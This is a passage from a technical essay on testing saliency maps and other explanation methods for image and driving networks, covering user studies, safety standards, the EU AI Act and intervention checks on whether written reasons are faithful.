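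Integrated gradients has a similar blind spot for how features combine. Let $a$ be 1 if the lettering on the sign is visible and 0 if it is not, and let $b$ do the same for the sign's border. One network needs either feature and another needs both:

$$f_{\text{either}} = a + b - ab, \qquad f_{\text{both}} = ab$$

With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an intact sign at $(1, 1)$, both features equal $\alpha$ along the straight path. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - \alpha$ for the first network and $\alpha$ for the second. Each integrates to 1/2, and the same holds for $b$:

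| | Score of lettering | Score of border | Output, intact sign | Output, lettering covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A sticker over the lettering makes the second network miss the sign, and its map gives no indication of this. The plain gradient does distinguish these two networks, since it is 0 for both features in the first and 1 for both in the second, but it could not distinguish P from Q. In either example, a single run with an altered sign is enough to tell the two networks apart. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also concerns how the output responds when a feature changes.

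### Finding a flaw that nobody has reported

Engineers often inspect saliency maps to look for spurious features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built flawed networks to test whether this works. The networks classified X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, or photographs of dogs. To create the flaws, the team added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

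To confirm each flaw, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the class associated with the signal. They counted a network as flawed if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class.

The maps marked the tag for both the flawed network and the normal one. On the dog photographs, the similarity between the plain gradient map and an ideal map of the tag alone was 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for the normal one. Integrated gradients gave 0.79 and 0.77. The similarity measure was SSIM, which Binder and colleagues criticised in the scrambling tests, so the exact values deserve some caution. Still, a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that a network relies on the tag, because the tag's sharp edges may be enough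 to make it show up.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may also have no tagged images to inspect. On untagged images, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced maps for flawed and normal networks with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak on the study's scale. The maps did differ, but an engineer usually has only one network and so can't compare them, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag. For the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the signal was known.

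The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had been told about possible spurious signals. The table gives their median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and the third method shows the training images that most influenced the prediction.

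| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told what to look for, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a network that nobody should use. Telling people what to look for did not lower the rating further with SmoothGrad. Only the people who were told what to look for and were given TCAV explanations rejected the flawed network.

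*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some types may reveal unknown spurious features. Even if an explanation contains this information, a person still has to notice it. When someone already suspects a particular signal, Adebayo and colleagues offer more practical advice, which is to compute maps on images that contain the signal, for the class that it goes with.

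### Predicting what a network will do

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it teaches people how a network behaves. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images and the network's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. If the maps were shown during the test, a map that simply gave away the answer would get a perfect score.

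A method's score is how accurately people who had seen its maps predicted the network's answers, divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps. In the first task, a network separated huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent of the time in the three sessions, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent for people without maps. Dividing the averages gives Grad-CAM a score of 82.5/61.6 ≈ 1.34.

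| Method | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

This is the best evidence that maps can help people. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved results on the huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so on the leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart. The control in the bottom row uses maps of what tends to draw the eye, computed without the network, so the gains do not come merely from having something extra to look at.

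None of the maps helped with the fox task, where the network often confused the two species. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the marked regions look alike in both species. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know which ear shape the network associates with which species. Across all methods and tasks, maps were less useful where the marked regions looked more similar. There were only three tasks, so much of this relationship could come from the difference between the fox task and the other two, but the explanation fits the problem well.

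Traffic signs may be more like the foxes than the huskies. If a network confuses a speed limit of 60 with one of 80, its map will probably mark the first digit in both cases, which is where a person would look. A map is much more likely to help if the network recognises a sign by the pole or the trees behind it.

The methods that did best on the deletion test were not the most useful to people, and usefulness tended, if anything, to fall slightly as deletion scores rose. A good deletion score therefore cannot replace a test with the engineers who will use the maps. Faithfulness still matters, because people can learn the wrong rule from an unfaithful map.

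### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A driver or analyst often needs to know whether to believe a particular answer from a network. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 online studies of 50 people each to test whether maps help people judge this. Most of the tasks used photographs of 200 bird species, so that ordinary participants could not rely on what they already knew.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. If a network identified 80 out of 100 birds correctly, these participants would believe about 58 of its correct answers and 13 of its wrong ones. About 81 percent of the answers they believed would be right, barely more than the 80 percent they would get by believing every answer.

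Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. No group saw the same predictions without maps, so the study can't show whether the maps caused it or people simply tend to believe a computer.

A harder task avoids part of this problem. People saw four possible answers for one bird, each with its own map and no species name, and had to choose the correct one. Guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

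| Grad-CAM maps of birds | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People found the correct answer | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| People found the network's own answer | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network was wrong, people could often still tell from the map which answer it had chosen, but they did no better than chance at finding the correct one. The map thus carried almost no information about whether the network's answer was right. Scores for how well a map covers the object did not predict how people performed.

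At the end, participants said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percent in a low-risk setting such as identifying birds and by 10.9 percent in a high-risk one such as driving. So they valued explanations more when the risk was higher, although the explanations had hardly helped them find mistakes.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which they tend to give inconsistently. The criticism concerns HIVE's treatment of networks that compare image parts with stored examples, and it applies less to the choice between four answers. A more important limit is that the participants were neither bird experts nor engineers. Someone who has seen thousands of maps from one network may well notice differences that they missed.

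### Testing the stories that people tell about maps

Experts can also read too much into a map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers on networks that learn by trial and error, mostly from playing Atari games. They found 46 claims about the networks' behaviour based on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation, for example that a network playing a racing game recognises the time of day from the background colour and prepares for a new race. Only three came with any further experiment.

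They then tested three claims of their own with software that can change the state of a game, for example by moving an enemy, and redraw the screen. This avoids the strange images that covering pixels with grey patches creates.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often mark a gap in the wall brightly, which suggests that the network has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the brightness should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. In a test, the brightness faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The network therefore does not respond to every gap in the same way. It may still aim at some gaps, since the test measured only the map and not where the ball went.

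The test in Amidar, a maze game, did measure behaviour. The map marked the displayed score about as brightly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The network then played worse, by different amounts, while the brightness of the score on the map stayed close to its usual pattern. The correlation between the change in play and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. So the map correctly highlighted a spurious feature, like the number that de Haan and colleagues put in the corner of their game screens, but it did not show how much damage the feature would do.

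The last claim was that the network responds to enemies when they come close, because close enemies looked brighter to people watching the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues recommend making each claim falsifiable by stating what the map marks, what the network has supposedly learned and how it should behave as a result. For a car, the claim might be that the map marks a cyclist, that the network has learned to recognise cyclists, and that the car will therefore slow down for one anywhere in its lane. A simulator can test this by moving or removing the cyclist, or by changing the bicycle's colour. NVIDIA applied the same logic to PilotNet by shifting parts of the image, though it moved pixels instead of objects.

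### Passengers, drivers and security analysts

Studies in cars have mostly tested simpler displays than gradient maps. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) used mixed reality to show passengers on real roads what the car perceived, where its attention was focused, or both. Showing what the car perceived increased passengers' trust, feeling of safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reasons for the car's actions.

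More explanation is not always better. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), drivers reported the most trust when the explanation covered what a scene meant as well as what was in it, but they also found this explanation more demanding. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, an online study with 216 people, participants rated displays of a car's predictions worse than displays of its perception or planned manoeuvres.

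Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that the right amount of explanation depends on what the driver has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant and may distract if the driver is already watching the pedestrian, but it could be critical to safety if the driver has not noticed them. They also cite a review of 59 studies which found that developers mostly decide what to explain, with little user involvement.

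Almost all of these results concern trust and comfort, which are not benefits if the car is about to make a mistake. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025), on remote assistance for automated vehicles, warns that badly chosen explanations can lead to complacency and too much trust. A safety study would have to include drives in which the car makes a mistake, and measure whether people with the display step in sooner than people without it.

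Security analysts are a different audience because checking doubtful answers is their job. But *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites research by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts rarely used an explanation tool at their workplace and were no more accurate with it. It also cites Rastogi and colleagues, who found that generic explanations often fail analysts who have many alerts and little time. Byte maps of malware probably have this problem too, because they take extra work to read.

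Fraud analysts interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) were somewhat more positive. One said explanations can point to parts of the data that deserve a closer look. Another double-checked the explanations and expected to work faster after coming to trust them. Part of that speed would presumably come from checking less, which is an improvement only if the explanations are reliable.

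### What standards and the law require

The main standards that safety assessors use for road vehicles set few requirements for explanations. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. It was written with conventional software in mind and does not require a neural network's decisions to be explainable. A network that misses a pedestrian may have no fault in this sense, because the hardware and the code are working as designed.

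ISO 21448 addresses that case by covering hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that could lead to dangerous behaviour, and reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. Saliency maps can help with this search. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, builds on both standards for systems that use AI and calls for a reasoned argument that the AI is safe enough. An explanation method can contribute evidence to such an argument, but the argument must also include reasons to trust the method.

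UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, in which developers set out their claims, arguments and evidence. Developers are largely free to choose their techniques, so an assessor could accept a saliency map as evidence, but could also ask what tests show that the map is faithful to the developer's network.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has more provisions on explanation, but few of them apply to cars. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee these systems can interpret the output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The results of HIVE suggest that a map could help people interpret the output while making them less aware of that tendency. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain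 decisions that significantly affect them, for example in employment or credit.

Under Article 2, however, most of the Act does not apply to vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval rules. The Act instead amends the vehicle regulations to make the European Commission take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components. A carmaker's detailed duties thus come from vehicle law. The high-risk requirements mostly do not apply to malware detectors either, because, according to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

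### Why chosen frames cannot establish a failure rate

A safety case has to support a claim such as "the car fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians". A set of sensible saliency maps does little to support such a claim, because the developer chose the frames and they may not resemble what the car will meet on the road.

Choosing the frames at random would be an improvement, but not a sufficient one. If the true rate of bad maps is $p$ and the frames are independent, the chance of seeing no bad map among $n$ frames is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual level of confidence:

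$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if all fifty maps an assessor checks are good, about one frame in 17 could still produce a bad map. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 maps, all of them good. These could not simply come from 17 minutes of film at 30 frames a second, because successive video frames are nearly identical.

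Even then, the result would be the rate of strange-looking maps, not the rate of failures. A car can brake too late even when its map marks the pedestrian perfectly, because the map does not show whether the braking force is right. A car can also drive safely with an odd map. The worst failures may not appear in the maps at all, because a detector that misses a pedestrian leaves no detection to explain. The maps also cannot serve as an alarm on the road, because too many of ThirdEye's alarms were false.

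Maps are more useful earlier in the work, when engineers are deciding what to test. Suppose that the maps of a braking network often mark the white stripes of the crossing as well as the pedestrian. The engineers record a possible hazard, that the network may brake late for people who cross elsewhere. They simulate 1,000 encounters with the stripes and the same 1,000 without them. If the car brakes in time in 990 encounters with the stripes and 930 without, the engineers can include the measured difference in the safety case, and they know which data to collect. If the results are the same, they can drop that concern for the conditions they simulated. In both cases the map was used to suggest the experiment, so it did not matter much whether it was entirely faithful, since a misleading map would have wasted some simulation time.

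A map that shows nothing suspicious is a poor reason to skip a test, as the tag and blur experiments show. An assessor who finds a map in a safety case can ask what the developer would have done differently if the map had looked wrong, and whether anyone ran the corresponding test.

### Concepts, stored examples and written reasons

An intervention test shows what happens when the stripes are removed, but only if someone thinks to remove them. Several other methods are meant to identify more directly what a network has recognised.

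TCAV starts from a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes. The user collects images that show stripes and others that don't, records the activations of one layer for both, and finds the direction $v$ in which the two groups differ. The score for a class is the share of its $N$ images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{x : \nabla h(x) \cdot v > 0\big\}$$

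Here $h$ computes the class score from that layer's activations, and the gradient is with respect to those activations. If a step towards "red" raises the "stop sign" score for 90 of 100 stop signs, the TCAV score is 0.9. This score shows what the network responds to, and it can separate colour from lettering even though both lie on the same pixels. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the saliency methods. But it missed reliance on the blurred background even when they tested for it, and it detected none of the signals when they left the signal out of the list of concepts.

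Other networks provide explanations based on comparison. ProtoPNet stores small patches of training images and classifies a bird by how closely parts of it resemble them, so its explanation amounts to "this wing looks like that wing". People in the HIVE studies still believed 53.6 percent of its wrong predictions, compared with 67.2 percent for Grad-CAM. Their judgments of which patches looked alike also often differed from those of such networks. For ProtoTree, a related design, the correlation between the participants' similarity ratings and the network's was 0.06. These explanations show which patches match but not whether they match in colour, texture or shape, so they only partly explain why the network made its prediction.

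Driving models that combine vision and language can write out a reason, such as "slowing for a cyclist who may turn left". Written reasons can describe intentions, rules of the road and absent objects, which no heat map can show. Rakotonirainy and colleagues plan to generate explanations with such models, following patterns in how 37 experienced drivers, including instructors, explained their own driving. They would also adjust the wording so that a busy driver can understand it quickly.

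Easier wording doesn't make a reason more faithful, and it may make a false one more convincing. A model trained on human explanations learns to write what a person would say about the scene. A cyclist, for example, may be a good reason to slow down without being the reason the car slowed. If the model computes the path before it writes the reason, the reason cannot have influenced the path. If it writes the reason first and then computes the path from both the text and the image, the text still may not have affected the path.

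Engineers can also check this by intervention. They can keep the image and change the written reason to "the road ahead is clear". If the car still slows by the same amount, the written reason had little to do with the decision. They can also remove the cyclist from the scene and keep everything else the same. If the car slows anyway, the reason was wrong, however sensible it sounded. A reason that passes both checks in one scene may fail in the next, so engineers need to repeat the checks over many scenes and report how often the reasons pass.
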